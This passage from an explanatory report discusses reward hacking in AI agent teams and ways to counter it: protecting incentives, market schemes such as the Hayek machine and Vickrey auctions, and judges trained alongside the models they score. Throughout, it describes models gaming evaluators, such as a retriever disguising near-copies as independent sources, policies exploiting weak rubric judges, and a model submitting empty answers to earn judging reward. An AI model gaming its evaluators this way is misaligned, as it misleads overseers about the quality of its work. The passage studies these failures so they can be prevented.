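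Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt consider stability hard to prove. The designer also needs a correct map of causes and effects. Experiments alone can't identify most effects that extend over several steps, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions to calculate them.

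A simple version of this approach freezes a model of someone's preferences and uses it as the reward. LEAD-RL's fixed judge is similar in that agents can't gain by changing it, but they can still mislead it with their reports. Separating good research from persuasion is much harder than protecting a file of notes, because the same sentence can contain both.

### Components that pay for their inputs

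In a market, the component that uses an output also evaluates it, and loses money if it pays too much. Eric Baum's Hayek machine, from the late 1990s, worked this way. Simple agents bid for the right to act next, and the winner paid its bid to the agent that acted before it. The winner then collected the next agent's bid, plus any external reward from its own action.

Two property rules keep free-riders out. Only one agent at a time owns the right to act, so others can't sell work they haven't bought. Payments between agents create no new money, so a group can't get rich by trading in circles.

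Suppose an accepted report earns 100 points, and passages from independent sources give it a 75% chance of acceptance.

| Component | Pays for its input | Receives on average | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Writer | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Checker | 65 | 75 | 10 |

If the retriever supplied near-copies instead and the chance of acceptance fell to 25%, a well-informed checker would pay at most 25 for the draft, so the writer would pay at most 25 for the passages. An agent that bought passages and resold them unchanged could not expect to profit.

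These prices act as estimates of the final result, as did the scores that rewarded a retriever for passages that merely repeated the question. In both cases, the writer bears the loss when the estimate is wrong. In a market, however, the writer decides what to pay, so it has a reason to check the passages and can pay less for unhelpful ones.

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang et al., 2020) uses Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Agents therefore do best by bidding their estimate of what the right to act is worth. Each agent has a clone that can make the same bid, so the winner pays the full value. Under these rules, the best policy for the whole system is a Nash equilibrium of self-interested agents. The agents have to learn from experience what each opportunity is worth.

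This result doesn't guarantee that learning will reach the best equilibrium. Buyers must also be able to judge what they are buying. A retriever that disguises near-copies as independent sources can keep charging 50 until the writer learns to bid less. If it finds new disguises faster than the writer learns to detect them, it will keep profiting, so the market also depends on the relative scale of the retriever and writer. If the disguise fools the graders as well, every component can profit. When the good being sold is text, a writer that can read the passages before paying also has no need to buy them.

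### Training judges alongside the models they score

Developers can also try to improve the evaluator during training so that it doesn't fall behind. Experiments with fixed evaluators show why this might help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges that marked answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the final checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. However, the panel still rejected some of the criteria that the stronger judge had newly credited.

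The damage that errors do depends on more than their number. In experiments with programs that check answers, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that two fixes that removed the same number of errors could produce models whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. Hacking increased as the same errors occurred across more prompts. Updating a judge to make fewer mistakes may therefore leave the most harmful ones in place.

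*Cooper* (2025) trains a language model and its reward model together, and combines the learned reward with rules that check answers. The combination performed better than either reward alone, and the researchers credit the reward model's updates with countering reward hacking. That comparison can't show how much the updates contributed, since combining two rewards may help even if neither changes. The updates also depend on other language models, whose mistakes could carry over.

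Other systems train the judge to distinguish a model's outputs from reference examples. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) uses this method for musical accompaniment, and *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses it for reasoning. The model gets a higher reward when the judge rates its output as more like a reference. The judge keeps training on the model's newest outputs, so if an exploit starts to work, the judge soon receives examples of it labelled as generated.

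Both systems also have to stop the judge from improving too quickly. In the music system, the judge gets one update for every five updates to the model during the first 200 steps. After that, it learns only while the average reward it gives the model is above 1.0. The reasoning system has a gate that skips some of the judge's updates. Because the judge catches up after the model has started to score well, the model may have some time to benefit from a new exploit.

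A judge of this kind measures how closely an answer resembles the references, so it may reject a correct answer in an unusual form or accept a wrong one in a familiar form. The reasoning system has no other reward to correct the judge's mistakes, so its researchers also track how closely the judge's scores follow the actual errors in the answers.

*V₁* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to assess pairs of solutions. It sets a firmer standard for judging by rewarding the model when its scores match the results of test cases, which determine whether each solution is correct. Training both skills together produced better first attempts than ordinary reinforcement learning.

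Even with correct labels, one role can make the other's job too easy. If the judge trains on pairs of wrong solutions, the model may learn to submit empty answers, which are easy to recognise as wrong. Suppose the model solves 10% of hard problems and earns an average of 0.7 for judging its real attempts. Real attempts then earn an average total of 0.8 across the two roles, while empty answers earn 1, all of it from judging. If the judge trains only on pairs with at least one correct solution, a model that submits only empty answers can't earn this reward.

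The research assistant has no test cases that could settle whether a report is correct and properly supported. If its judge learned only from the writer's drafts and its own verdicts, the judge and the writer could come to miss the same errors. Zhang lists this drift between judge and policy among the failures of agent teams.
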